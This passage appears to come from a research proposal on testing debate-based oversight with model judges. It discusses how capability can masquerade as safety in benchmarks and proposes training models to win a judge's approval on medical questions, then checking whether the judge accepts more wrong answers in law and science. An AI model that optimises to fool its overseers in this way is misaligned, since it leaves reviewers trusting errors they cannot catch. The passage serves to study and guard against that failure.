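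Using model judges would cut the cost, but a judge model that does well with debate in medicine, law and science may just be a capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in tests of AI safety. It gave chat models a general ability score based on 12 standard benchmarks, including MedQA. A single factor explained about 71 per cent of the differences between the models on those benchmarks, and scores on several supposed safety tests closely followed it. Researchers should therefore keep the judge the same and measure how much the protocol adds to its unaided accuracy.

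Researchers should also repeat the test with models trained to win the judge's approval. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Confirmed diagnoses would reveal these errors in medicine, so researchers could train the models only on medical questions and then check the judge's accuracy in law and science, where its mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed. If the judge remained accurate in medicine but accepted more wrong answers in law and science as training continued, good medical results would be no reason to trust the protocol on questions about care homes, pensions or future AI.
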